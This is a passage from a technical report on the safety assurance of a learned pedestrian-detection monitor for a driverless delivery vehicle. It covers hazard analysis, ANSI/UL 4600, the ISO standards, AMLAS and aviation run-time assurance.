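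| Requirement | What it follows from | Value for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Stopping distance | Alarm at least 15 m before the pedestrian, or 22 m on a slippery road |
| Missed alarms | The detector's failures and the tolerable risk | At most one in ten of the detector's failures |
| False alarms | The danger of a hard stop | At most one needless stop in 100 hours |
| Covered conditions | The triggering conditions | Low sun, dark clothing against a dark background, people half hidden by parked cars, and so on |

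### The monitor's own unsafe actions

The monitor's alarm applies the brakes, so it is also a control action. Engineers can ask the same four questions about it as about any other control action.

| Unsafe action | Example at 10 m/s | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Detector and monitor both miss the woman at the hedge, and the vehicle hits her at full speed | A limit on missed alarms for each listed condition |
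| An alarm that causes harm | The vehicle stops hard for a shadow with a van 10 m behind | A limit on false alarms, and gentler braking where there is room |
| An alarm too late | The alarm comes at 10 m instead of 15 m, and the vehicle is still doing 7 m/s when it reaches her | A deadline in metres |
| An alarm withdrawn too soon | Braking ends after one second, with the vehicle at 5 m/s and 2.5 m from her | An alarm that stays on until the vehicle has stopped and the path is clear |

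If the alarm is half a second late, the vehicle travels 5 of the 10 metres it needs to stop before it starts braking, and it is still moving at about 70% of its original speed at the end of the 10 metres.

An alarm can end too soon because the monitor scores each image separately. As the vehicle gets closer, the pedestrian may partly leave the picture, so that the score drops below the threshold when the danger is greatest. Holding the alarm until the vehicle has stopped prevents this, but it also turns every momentary false alarm into a complete stop.

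In the false-alarm example, if the van's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as the delivery vehicle, the van needs a gap of 15 metres, but it has only 10. An earlier alarm would reduce the danger. If the monitor reacts 30 metres from the pedestrian instead of 15, the delivery vehicle can stop by braking at only 2 m/s², which gives the van much more time. The braking system in Gautham and colleagues' example already works in steps, from a warning through two levels of partial braking to full braking. A learned monitor could use similar steps, with a low score triggering gentle slowing and a high one an emergency stop. But at 30 metres a pedestrian is smaller in the image and less certain to step out, so earlier alarms are likely to be false more often.

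As in the STPA example of the two controllers, an alarm that reaches the brakes but not the drive motor leaves the vehicle braking while the motor still drives it. Even a perfect monitor would not prevent this, so the requirements have to cover the whole path from the alarm to the wheels.

### Starting from the safety case

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive monitoring needs from the safety case. For each claim in it, they identify what could happen on the road that would defeat the claim. They then define what to monitor for each piece of counter-evidence, the criterion for judging it, and the value that triggers a response.

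One claim in the example is that the object detector meets its safety requirement. Poor detection in operation would be evidence against this claim, so the measure is missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet. The trigger is a rate 10% above the rate in tests. Because the detector did comfortably better in tests than the requirement demanded, the trigger goes off while the vehicles are still within the requirement. Other triggers are camera images outside the range of the test data, a camera calibration more than six months old, and an unapproved version of the software.

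Their notion of a monitor is broad enough to include maintenance records and incident reports. Of these examples, the check on camera images most resembles a learned monitor. The method also works for claims about the learned monitor itself. If the delivery vehicle's safety case claims that alarms come at least 15 metres ahead, then an emergency stop in which the alarm came at 11 metres is counter-evidence, and somebody has to record it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method on a simplified case and leave its evaluation to later work.

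A vehicle cannot count the pedestrians it misses, because it has no record of them. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a pedestrian on a crossing. A safety engineer would want the probability of a missed detection while the vehicle drives, but no one can measure it directly. The detector's developers may offer substitutes, such as the disagreement among several differently trained copies of the model, or external factors such as weather, time of day and speed. The safety case must then also support the claim that the substitute rises and falls with the actual misses.

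### Searching for the hazard boundary

Experts using a fault tree cannot foresee every combination of scene and detector error. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents MLCSHE, a method that automates part of this analysis. It uses simulation to search for the boundary between component behaviour that the rest of the system can tolerate and behaviour that leads to a safety violation.

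The search sets the detector's output directly instead of running the real detector. For instance, it can make a vehicle appear at one place in the image, drift to another and then vanish. Seven parameters describe the scenario, including the shape of the road, the weather and the number of pedestrians. The search can also add up to two false or distorted objects with 11 parameters each, for a total of up to 29. Because the search sets the outputs, the boundary applies to any detector that might produce them rather than to one trained model.

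MLCSHE splits this space into two populations of candidates, one of scenarios and one of detector behaviours. It evolves each population separately by keeping the better candidates, recombining them and adding random changes. It scores each candidate by pairing it with selected members of the other population and simulating each pair. The simulator moves pedestrians at random, so the same pair can be safe in one run and unsafe in the next. The researchers therefore define the boundary as a 10% probability of violation.

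They tested the method on Pylot, an open-source driving system, with the rule that the car must stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front. Each run was limited to 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each, and they ran each method ten times. The table gives the average number of distinct points found near the boundary, using the loosest of their three main settings for what counts as distinct. Closeness is on a scale from 0 to 1, where smaller values are stricter.

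| Required closeness to the boundary | MLCSHE | Standard genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 166.8 | 66.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MLCSHE covers much of the boundary but locates it imprecisely. Its large advantage appears when points may lie up to 0.10 from the boundary, which is a loose tolerance given that the boundary itself is at a 10% chance of violation. At a tolerance of 0.03, it found no points, while the genetic algorithm found a few in a small region. Sharifi and colleagues expect more simulations to help, since the number of points was still growing when the budget ran out.

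For the delivery vehicle, such a map could show which misses matter. A half-second miss might be harmless at 30 metres but not at 16, for example. Developers could then train the monitor to react only to the misses that matter. However, the experiment concerns the gap to a vehicle ahead, not pedestrians, and the 2023 paper leaves building a monitor from the boundary to future work.

### Hazard analysis by language models

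Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, and several groups now have language models draft it. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using 3,000 cases from industrial ISO 26262 projects, 1,000 of them as the test set. All concern unintended drive force. The models had to describe the hazardous event and the people at risk, and then rate severity, exposure and controllability.

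With a few worked examples in the prompt, all nine models named the people at risk almost perfectly. They did much worse at describing the causes, where the best score for agreement with the experts' chain of events was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tended to omit details such as a downhill road, which determine whether anyone can still stop the car. For the final grade, the best macro-F1, which weights rare and common grades equally, was 0.261. A program with a few rules of thumb beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

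Asking the models to write out their reasoning made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The share of cases that should have been graded A, B or C but were graded only QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the test, and a result for a single type of malfunction is weak evidence about the others. Controllability was the weakest of the three ratings, and much of that judgement no longer applies when a vehicle has no driver. But omitting the context would be as harmful for a driverless vehicle as for any other car.

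Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool leaves less to the language model. The model proposes the losses, hazards and controllers, and ordinary software then creates an empty slot for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or justify leaving it empty, so it cannot skip a case, such as an alarm that ends too soon. For an emergency-braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, five older models listed from 45 (GPT-4o) to 183 (Claude Sonnet 4) unsafe actions per system. A higher count may simply reflect more repetition.

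The tool also checks the text for faults common in such drafts, including references to standards that do not exist and constraints too vague to test. It flags words like "adequate" and "timely", so "The monitor shall give a timely alarm" would fail until "timely" was replaced with a testable limit such as "at least 15 metres before the pedestrian".

It may be safer to have language models propose scenes and use a simulator to evaluate them. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, models describe obstructed views, clutter or narrow passages, and software turns the descriptions into layouts that the simulator can run. A poor suggestion then wastes some computing time but does not lead to a wrong grade in a safety case.

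### Hazards nobody thought of

None of these methods can identify a hazard outside its starting list. The slots in Tetteh and colleagues' tool fully cover the controllers that the model named, but there is no slot for a controller it left out. MLCSHE explores nothing beyond its 29 parameters. Schubert and colleagues warn that systematic analyses often rest on unstated assumptions, and that specialists may know of failures that the analyses miss. They recommend working both down from the hazards and up from the specialists' experience. This makes the list longer, but nobody can show that it is complete.

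The gap is a particular problem for a learned monitor, because the same list shapes its requirements, its training data and its tests. Suppose nobody considered a man who has fallen and is lying in the road. The detector was trained on people standing and walking, and the monitor on cases in which the detector missed such people. The test set contains no one lying down either, so the monitor can pass the tests for all four requirements and still give no alarm when the detector misses him. An out-of-distribution monitor does not need the list, but it may miss him just as it misses the woman at the hedge.

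## What ANSI/UL 4600 asks, and where a learned monitor fits

ANSI/UL 4600, at almost 300 pages, gives development teams a list of hazards they might not think of themselves, drawn from people who have seen other systems fail. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) cites two entries: lightning that strikes a moving vehicle, and black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. Like the woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, the tyre treads have little contrast with their background. A team that works through the list should come across this problem even if its own hazard analysis missed it.

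The standard lets the makers of the delivery vehicle use any sensors and software, with or without a learned monitor. "We're not standardizing the product," its lead technical contributor, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine. "We're standardizing the safety case." The makers have to argue that their vehicle is safe, and the standard sets rules for that argument.

### Clauses and prompts

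*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the structure of the 2023 edition. Clause numbers below come from that edition unless the text says otherwise. Chapters 5 to 17 set out the content of the safety case in numbered clauses, each with a list of "prompt elements", which are more detailed points for the safety case to address. UL grades the prompts as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and uses a fifth class, "pitfall", for mistakes to avoid.

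A team may leave out a topic that does not apply to its vehicle, but it has to justify the omission. The scope text of the third edition (UL, 2023) gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Because snow may still start to fall during a trip, the safety case has to argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. It also needs evidence that snow is rare enough where the vehicle operates for the occasional stop in a traffic lane to be an acceptable risk.

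The delivery vehicle, which works only by day, needs the same kind of argument for dusk. In older systems a person often enforces such limits, such as a pilot avoiding extreme weather. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an autonomous system must by default enforce them itself. A monitor of operating conditions is an obvious way to do this, but the vehicle can then enforce the exclusion of dusk from its ODD only as reliably as the monitor recognises dusk.

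In the scope text, UL tells teams to supplement its lists with whatever else matters for their product and ODD, and describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. A case like the man lying in the road may be missing from both UL's prompts and the team's own analysis.

### Three editions

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Work on the standard began later that year, following a talk at a UL event one month after the crash. A panel of 31 experts from developers, insurers, government, universities and a consumer group approved the text, and UL published it on 1 April 2020. The prompts in this first edition mostly concerned light road vehicles.

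The second edition was published on 15 March 2022, with revised requirements for safety cases, risk assessment, sensors and object tracking. UL had started a separate standard for trucks, but according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*, the experts decided that trucks did not differ enough from cars to need one. Trucking was therefore added to the third edition, published on 17 March 2023. According to UL's *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (2023), that edition also defines one form of safety performance indicator (SPI) more precisely and adds requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident.

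UL had expected to update UL 4600 about once a year. But in mid-2026 the American National Standards Institute's web store still listed the third edition, from 2023, as the most recent, and there was no public sign of a fourth.

UL sells the full text and lets registered users read it online for free. It also released the December 2019 voting draft for personal use. According to the draft's catalogue entry (UL, 2019), the vast majority of its content is identical to the first edition. The draft is a convenient introduction, but a team that relied on it would miss the 2022 changes to the chapters on risk and sensors, which matter a good deal for a monitor.

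### Who checks the safety case

Conformance requires two reviews. The development team assesses its own safety case, and an independent assessor then examines it.

The assessor's job has grown since the first edition. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a principal contributor's unofficial page, last updated in 2021, describes the job as mainly an audit of completeness and traceability. When the second edition came out, Koopman, who wrote *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), explained that the assessor now also had to judge the technical substance.

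This matters a lot for a learned monitor. Suppose the delivery vehicle's makers claim that the monitor catches nine in ten of the detector's failures. An auditor could confirm that a test report exists for the claim and move on. An assessor who judges the substance would have to ask whether the nine in ten were actual detector failures or only degraded images, and whether versions of the same photograph appear in both the training and test sets, as they almost certainly did in the York experiment with speed-limit signs.

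The independent assessor may work for the same company, at arm's length from the developers, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. Nobody awards a certificate, and a company need not announce that it conforms. UL Standards & Engagement notes on an undated page that companies may use the standard as guidance, and that the robotaxi company Waymo and the truck developer Aurora refer to it in their safety case documents. Such a reference does not mean that an independent assessor has approved the safety case.

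### Adding up the risk

UL 4600 defines safety for the vehicle as a whole. In Koopman and Widen's summary of its definitions, an "item" is safe if its overall risk after mitigation is acceptable, as defined in the safety case. The item can also include any infrastructure or remote service that the vehicle's safety relies on. UL 4600 counts property damage and injury to animals as losses, whereas ISO 26262 covers only harm to people.

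Koopman and Widen, writing when the third edition was current, cite prompt 6.1.1.3.a, which highly recommends summing the risks of the item. They observe that carmakers usually treat each hazard separately instead, and consider the vehicle safe if none of the individual risks is unreasonable.

The sum matters for a monitor that brakes, because it removes one risk and adds another. Suppose a fleet of delivery vehicles drives for a million hours and a pedestrian crosses a vehicle's path once every ten hours, or 100,000 times in all. The detector fails to report 100 of these pedestrians in time, and the monitor catches 90 of those failures. At the permitted rate of one false stop in 100 hours, the monitor also causes 10,000 needless stops. If one in 1,000 of those stops causes a rear-end collision, the monitor prevents up to 90 collisions and causes ten. On quiet streets, where a pedestrian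 crosses only once every 1,000 hours, the same monitor would prevent about one collision and still cause ten.

The numbers are invented. A van running into the back of a slow delivery vehicle usually does less harm than a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, so to add the two risks, the team has to decide how many damaged bumpers or minor neck injuries equal one injured pedestrian. The standard encourages the team to calculate a total, but UL's scope text leaves the comparison of severities to others as an ethical question.

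### Training data, faults, tests and updates

Chapter 8 covers the functions that replace the driver, including sensing and object tracking. UL asks for a credible argument that the vehicle will detect and classify the relevant objects within its ODD, with whatever sensors it has. The standard also covers the effects of incomplete or biased data, including training data. The delivery vehicle has two training sets to examine: the images of people used to train the detector, and the detector failures used to train the monitor. The second is likely to be smaller and more biased, because it contains only the failures that somebody found.

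A monitor can also be designed to catch the wrong kind of failure. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the back half of a long articulated bus it was following. The vehicle had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software tracked only the front half. A monitor trained to notice missed detections might well have raised no alarm, because the detector had worked. A check that every detected object also appears in the tracker's output would have been more likely to catch the failure.

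A monitor that has crashed because of a hardware or software failure raises no alarm, so the delivery vehicle could mistake it for a working monitor that sees no danger. Test scores do not reveal this problem, which bears on the chapter on dependability. The vehicle needs a way to distinguish the two cases, such as a regular signal confirming that the monitor is processing fresh images, with a controlled stop if the signal ends. A few lines of hand-written code can do this, and engineers can check them by conventional methods.

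Sections 10.6.6 and 10.6.7 contain the requirements on behaviour after an incident. Koopman and Widen describe a case that shows why they matter. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but could not avoid a second impact. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The hazard analysis for the delivery vehicle required an alarm that stays on until the vehicle has stopped and the path is clear. After a collision, an empty camera image is poor evidence of a clear path because the camera cannot see under the vehicle.

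UL 4600 requires the team to argue in the safety case that its combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and road tests is adequate, rather than to drive a fixed number of test miles. The team must make this argument for the initial vehicle and again for each software update. Clause 14.6.2 also requires it to mitigate the risks of updates.

An update to the detector can invalidate the evidence for a learned monitor, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. Suppose a new version of the detector finds more people in dark clothing but misses more cyclists. The monitor learned from the old detector's mistakes, and its catch rate was measured on them, so the team no longer knows how well the monitor works.

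*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to find such evidence, using the camera-based emergency braking of a factory vehicle as its example. The method attaches tags to the parts of the safety argument and expresses each piece of evidence as a metric or a logical formula. After a change, a query picks out the evidence that no longer holds. If the delivery vehicle's makers had tagged the monitor's test report with the detector version, the query would return the report. The method depends on those tags because the query cannot find unrecorded dependencies.

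### Three roles for a learned monitor

A learned monitor can reduce risk and supply data from the road, but it is also a trained component that needs its own safety argument. A safety case that includes it in all three roles has to support each one separately.

As a risk mitigation, the monitor keeps some of the detector's misses from ending in collisions. Clause 6.5.1 covers mitigation methods, and its prompt 6.5.1.3 highly recommends estimating the remaining risk from leading metrics, which give warning before a loss occurs, and then correcting them against the losses that follow. The estimate has to account for everything that affects the vehicle between the alarm and the stop, including road conditions.

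The monitor is a trained component, so it needs much the same kind of argument as the detector. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a pattern for arguing that the requirements on the trained model correctly express what the system needs from it, and that the model meets them. Test results support the second claim, but AMLAS also calls for an argument about the data and the training process. A monitor could pass its tests and still fail on the first claim. For instance, it might catch nine in ten of the detector's failures, as required, while most of the failures it misses involve children.

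The monitor provides field data by recording moments when the detector may have failed. Ratiu and colleagues give unexpected activations of fail-safes as an example of a leading indicator, and an emergency stop after an alarm fits that description. Note 16.2.2.6.2 of the standard rules out relying only on indicators that register harm after the event, so alarms are useful data for the SPIs that chapter 16 requires.

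However, if alarms fall by half after an update, the detector may have improved, or the monitor may have become worse at noticing the detector's failures. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) similarly argues that fewer interventions by safety drivers during test drives indicate better driving but are not evidence of safety. The ambiguity is worse when the same monitor protects the vehicle and measures the risk, because if it deteriorates, the vehicle is less protected and the team is less likely to find out. The team therefore needs a second source of evidence, such as incident reports or human review of a random sample of recordings in which no alarm occurred.

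### The delivery vehicle's argument

UL 4600 prescribes no layout for a safety case. The table shows one way to arrange the branch that contains the monitor, using the invented tolerances from the hazard analysis. The last column uses a technique that Ratiu and colleagues apply to the argument for SPIs. For a claim open to doubt, they write a "challenge claim" that would undermine it, then look for evidence that the challenge is true.

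| Claim | Evidence | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vehicle fails to respond in time to at most one crossing pedestrian in 10,000 | Claims 1.1 to 1.5 together | The hazard list leaves out some people, such as a man lying in the road |
| 1.1 The detector fails to report at most one in 1,000 in time | Labelled recordings that the developers kept out of training | The recordings contain few people in dark clothing |
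| 1.2 An alarm at 15 m, for nine in ten of those failures, is enough | Hazard analysis and brake tests | On wet leaves the vehicle needs 22 m |
| 1.3 The trained monitor achieves this in every listed condition | Recordings of the detector's failures, with records of the data and training | The test set has only a handful of failures in low sun |
| 1.4 Every alarm brings the vehicle to a stop | Tests of the whole path from alarm to wheels, with deliberate faults | The monitor has crashed and nobody has noticed |
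| 1.5 No shared cause defeats the detector and the monitor together more often than claim 1.3 allows | Analysis of shared parts, and tests with dirt and glare | Both use the same camera |
| 2. Needless stops do acceptably little harm | False alarms in ordinary driving, and an analysis of collisions from behind | Vans follow more closely in the new delivery area |
| 3. Claims 1 and 2 stay true in service | SPIs, and a review after every update | The new detector fails in ways the monitor has never seen |

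The figure in claim 1 follows from the others only because claim 1.3 concerns the monitor's performance on the detector's failures. A catch rate measured on other difficult images, however high, could not replace claim 1.3.

The figures also leave no margin. Suppose one alarm in 100 fails to stop the vehicle. The monitor raises no alarm for 10% of the detector's misses, and another 0.9% (one in 100 of the remaining 90%) produce an alarm but no stop. The vehicle therefore fails to respond to 10.9% of the detector's misses, or slightly more than one pedestrian in 10,000, and claim 1 is false. The team has to require better performance from the monitor or the detector, or accept a higher figure in claim 1.

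An assessor would probably press hardest on claims 1.3 and 1.5. Both are hard to support because the detector seldom fails, which leaves few failures on which to test the monitor, and the most worrying failures may have a cause that affects both the detector and the monitor.

### What the standard leaves open

UL 4600 does not determine whether one in 10,000 is good enough, because it sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. Its definition of "safe" refers to the safety case, so, as Koopman and Widen note, the people who write the safety case decide what the word means for their product. Another company could choose one in 5,000 and also conform, if its argument is sound and its assessor accepts it.

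The standard's scope also excludes human supervision. If an alarm in the delivery vehicle called a remote operator instead of applying the brakes, UL 4600 would cover sending the call and the vehicle's response to the operator's commands, but not whether the operator reacts in time. The scope expressly excludes safety credit for people who help with the driving, so a team that wanted credit for the operator would have to justify it outside the standard.

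Companies do not have to publish the safety case or show it to outsiders. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessment report describes how far the company has met the requirements but leaves out the contents of the safety case. Someone who lives where the delivery vehicle drives could therefore learn that it conforms to the standard, if the company chose to say so, without learning how many pedestrians the monitor misses.

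The same page addresses the objection that a standard for such new technology would lock in outdated methods. UL 4600 requires the safety case to give a credible explanation of why the vehicle is acceptably safe, but it doesn't require any specific technology or design. Developments since 2020 support this reply, because a list of approved monitors from that year would have excluded those that compare a driving model's written reasoning with its planned path.

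The reply is less convincing as a reason for not setting an acceptable level of risk. A limit on collisions with pedestrians would not go out of date in the same way, because it does not specify a technology. UL leaves the level out for a different reason, that it regards acceptable risk as a matter of law, policy and ethics. That is reasonable for a standards body, but until someone else sets the level, the developers choose it, and the assessor who reviews their choice may be a colleague.

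Some engineers look to other standards to fill part of the gap. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600's approach to safety cases with ISO 5083, an automated driving standard that the paper describes as adding risk criteria and validation metrics.

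## How other safety standards treat a monitor that is itself learned

UL 4600 accepts any monitor that a vehicle's makers can argue for. Other frameworks are more specific about what a monitor may contribute to a safety argument, and they differ on whether it may be a trained model. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TR 5469 allow for one, while the main aviation standard for run-time monitors assumes conventional software. ISO sells the full text of its standards, so the public material on two of the newest, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, is mostly abstracts, previews and papers, some by committee members.

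### ISO 26262 and the split between a function and its checker

Under ISO 26262, a monitor can lower the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of the part it checks. Engineers do this through decomposition, which splits one requirement between two parts. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM (quality management).

ISO sets two conditions. Each part must be able to meet the original requirement by itself, and the parts must be independent enough that a failure in one does not spread to the other and no shared cause disables both. Two copies of the same program normally fail the independence condition.

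When the parts are a function and its checker, ISO recommends giving the checker the higher grade. This is convenient if the checker is a short hand-written program, because the team can develop it to ASIL D and leave the neural network at QM. In the delivery vehicle, however, the strictest grade falls on the learned monitor, which is a second neural network, and Salay and Czarnecki's estimates suggest that many of the standard's verification methods do not work on neural networks.

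The monitor would also have difficulty meeting the condition that each part suffice alone. Catching nine in ten of the detector's failures is enough in combination with a good detector, but it still lets one in ten through. Decomposition also concerns how rigorously the parts are developed rather than how often they fail, so it does not use the delivery vehicle's target of one failure in 10,000.

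*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes avoiding the problem of a learned monitor by generating the monitor from formal specifications of acceptable behaviour, which engineers write. The resulting monitor is deterministic, and an assessor can trace each alarm back to a safety goal. The paper argues that such a monitor counts as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262, regardless of how the AI it checks works internally. That is plausible for rules about speed or distance, but a rule applied to the detector's output cannot catch a pedestrian the detector missed.

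### ISO 21448

Under ISO 21448, engineers identify the triggering conditions, change the design or restrict its use, and then show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. A monitor is one possible design change, and engineers can credit it with as much risk reduction as the evidence supports. The standard has no integrity levels and does not require the monitor to be simple.

A trained monitor has its own weaknesses and triggering conditions, so the analysis has to cover it too. Low sun may make the detector and the monitor fail at once, so the team has to test them together in low sun. Testing them separately would not show how often they fail on the same person. According to the slides *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), ISO 21448 discusses machine learning in Annex D.2.

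### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. According to ISO's abstract, it applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it would cover the delivery vehicle but not a drone. UL's *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts clauses from three parts of the older ISO 26262 to address malfunctions, and extends the concepts of the older ISO 21448 to address performance shortfalls.

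Hawkins, who sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO one, lists the requirements that matter most for a monitor. Developers must define sufficient measures to reduce the risk from the AI components' errors, and must justify why the chosen combination is effective. The measures can be architectural, such as a monitor, or part of the development process, such as better training data. In his example of a road-sign detector, a pre-processing step serves as a simple input monitor, in this report's terms, by rejecting images that are too dark or noisy or that show camera damage. A rejected image could then trigger a safe state for the whole vehicle.

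Other safety standards apply to trained monitors too. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the whole AI system and its models within the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, which implies that a learned monitor needs its own safety requirements, data and verification. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* shows how those requirements might be set, using an AI module that monitors whether a vehicle is inside its permitted area. The paper derives the module's requirements from the system's ISO 21448 requirements, a hazard analysis and the desired safety properties, as it would for any other AI component.

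The requirements have to start from error rates for the AI component, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into these rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not provide this breakdown for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under some conditions but can ask a person to take over. The objection seems at least as strong for a vehicle that has no person to take over. The figure of nine in ten for the delivery vehicle came from an invented tolerance, and a real team following ISO/PAS 8800 would have to find and defend its own.

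ISO has started to consider a full international standard on AI safety in road vehicles. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) records a proposal, received on 3 March 2026, for a part with general requirements for all types of AI. Later parts would refine these requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. The proposal is at the earliest stage of ISO's process, so it is unlikely to produce detailed rules for trained monitors soon.

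ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system. Simkin (2021) described its planned scope as guidance on the steps for developing and validating a vehicle with such a system, and Egawa and Mariani list an annex on safety and cybersecurity for AI. BSI's catalogue lists the identical British edition, *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025), as current and published on 31 May 2025. None of these public descriptions covers what a monitor may contribute or whether it may be a trained model.

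### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its classes of AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses trained monitors more directly than any of the road-vehicle standards. It is a technical report on AI in safety functions of all kinds, from factory machines to vehicles. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

The report classifies AI by use and by technology. The table applies the usage levels to the delivery vehicle's monitor, and its examples are one interpretation of the report's definitions.

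| Usage level | Role of the AI | The monitor belongs here if ... |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automated decisions in a safety-related system | its alarm applies the brakes and the safety case relies on it |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but makes no automated decisions | it reports on the detector's condition to a technician, who decides whether to withdraw the vehicle |
| B1, B2 | Serves only as a development tool | it helps engineers choose the limits for a hand-written monitor and never runs in the vehicle |
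| C | Affects the safety function only indirectly | it adds protection that the safety case does not need |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function | it only records data, on a separate computer |

The same trained model can thus fall under A1 or C, depending on what the team claims for it in the safety case. Level C explicitly includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. A team that cannot support a claim for its monitor might want to install it under level C, but would first have to show that the monitor's needless stops do acceptably little harm.

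The technology classes depend on how far engineers can assure the AI. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to reduce the risk sufficiently, and engineers can identify them. For Class III, no such methods are known. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, and it offers no route for Class III at any usage level except D. It also restricts levels A1 to C to models that stop learning before they go into service. A learned monitor that triggers braking therefore has a route under the report only if the team can justify Class II by naming the properties the monitor needs and the methods that would demonstrate them.

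The report lets developers build a monitor with or without AI, but they have to justify using AI by how independent the monitor is from the primary system. One of its examples is a simpler network that learns from the main model's outputs and then, with labelled data, predicts how far to trust them. This could work well as a confidence estimate, but it is an awkward example of independence, because a network that learns from the main model may also learn to miss the people that model misses.

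Egawa and Mariani list ways to make AI components more diverse: different teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensors, self-checks and types of AI. Running the delivery vehicle's monitor on a separate computer would protect it from a crash of the detector's computer but not from low sun. A thermal camera would help detect a person in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, because it measures heat rather than colour. The list gives no weights, so a team cannot add up the differences to calculate a degree of independence.

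According to the report, even good statistical tests give only a confidence interval for the error rate, not a hard upper bound, and only if the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. The report suggests including rare but severe events in the data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. A test set for the monitor would then contain far more cases of children running out from behind vans than occur in an ordinary day's deliveries.

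TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, but its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will add them. According to DIN's German project entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Part 1 covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe. The series was still in draft in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, 2026).

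### AMLAS applied twice

AMLAS, the University of York's free guidance on assuring trained components, provides a process for the second safety argument that a learned monitor needs. It has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument. For the delivery vehicle's monitor, they might run as follows:

1. Scoping: the team assigns the monitor its share of the vehicle's safety requirements, such as an alarm at least 15 metres before the pedestrian.
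2. Requirements: it turns this into limits on missed and false alarms for each listed condition.
3. Data: it collects separate sets of detector failures and successes for training, for testing during development and for final verification.
4. Learning: it trains the monitor and records the reasons for its choice of model.
5. Verification: it tests the monitor on data that the developers have not used.
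6. Deployment: it installs the monitor and shows that the vehicle stays safe when the monitor is wrong.

When the component is a monitor, the team has to finish the detector first, because the monitor's data consist of the detector's mistakes. The team also needs images that were not in the detector's training set. A detector usually does better on images it was trained on, so its failures there are fewer and may differ in kind from its failures on the street.

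The deployment stage is the hardest to complete. The team can argue that the monitor catches the detector's errors, but making the same argument for the monitor would require a second monitor, and so on without end. The argument eventually has to rest on something else, such as a lower speed, a hand-written rule that uses radar, or an explicit decision to accept the remaining risk.

### Aviation: run-time assurance

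Aviation engineers have made the monitor central to the safety argument. The American standard ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, an architecture that lets an aircraft use a function that nobody can fully verify before flight. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) explains its four parts. The AI component's output counts as "unassured" even when its inputs are sound. A monitor checks the component's behaviour throughout the flight. If the component fails this check, a switch transfers control to a fallback that engineers have assured by conventional means, usually with some loss of performance.

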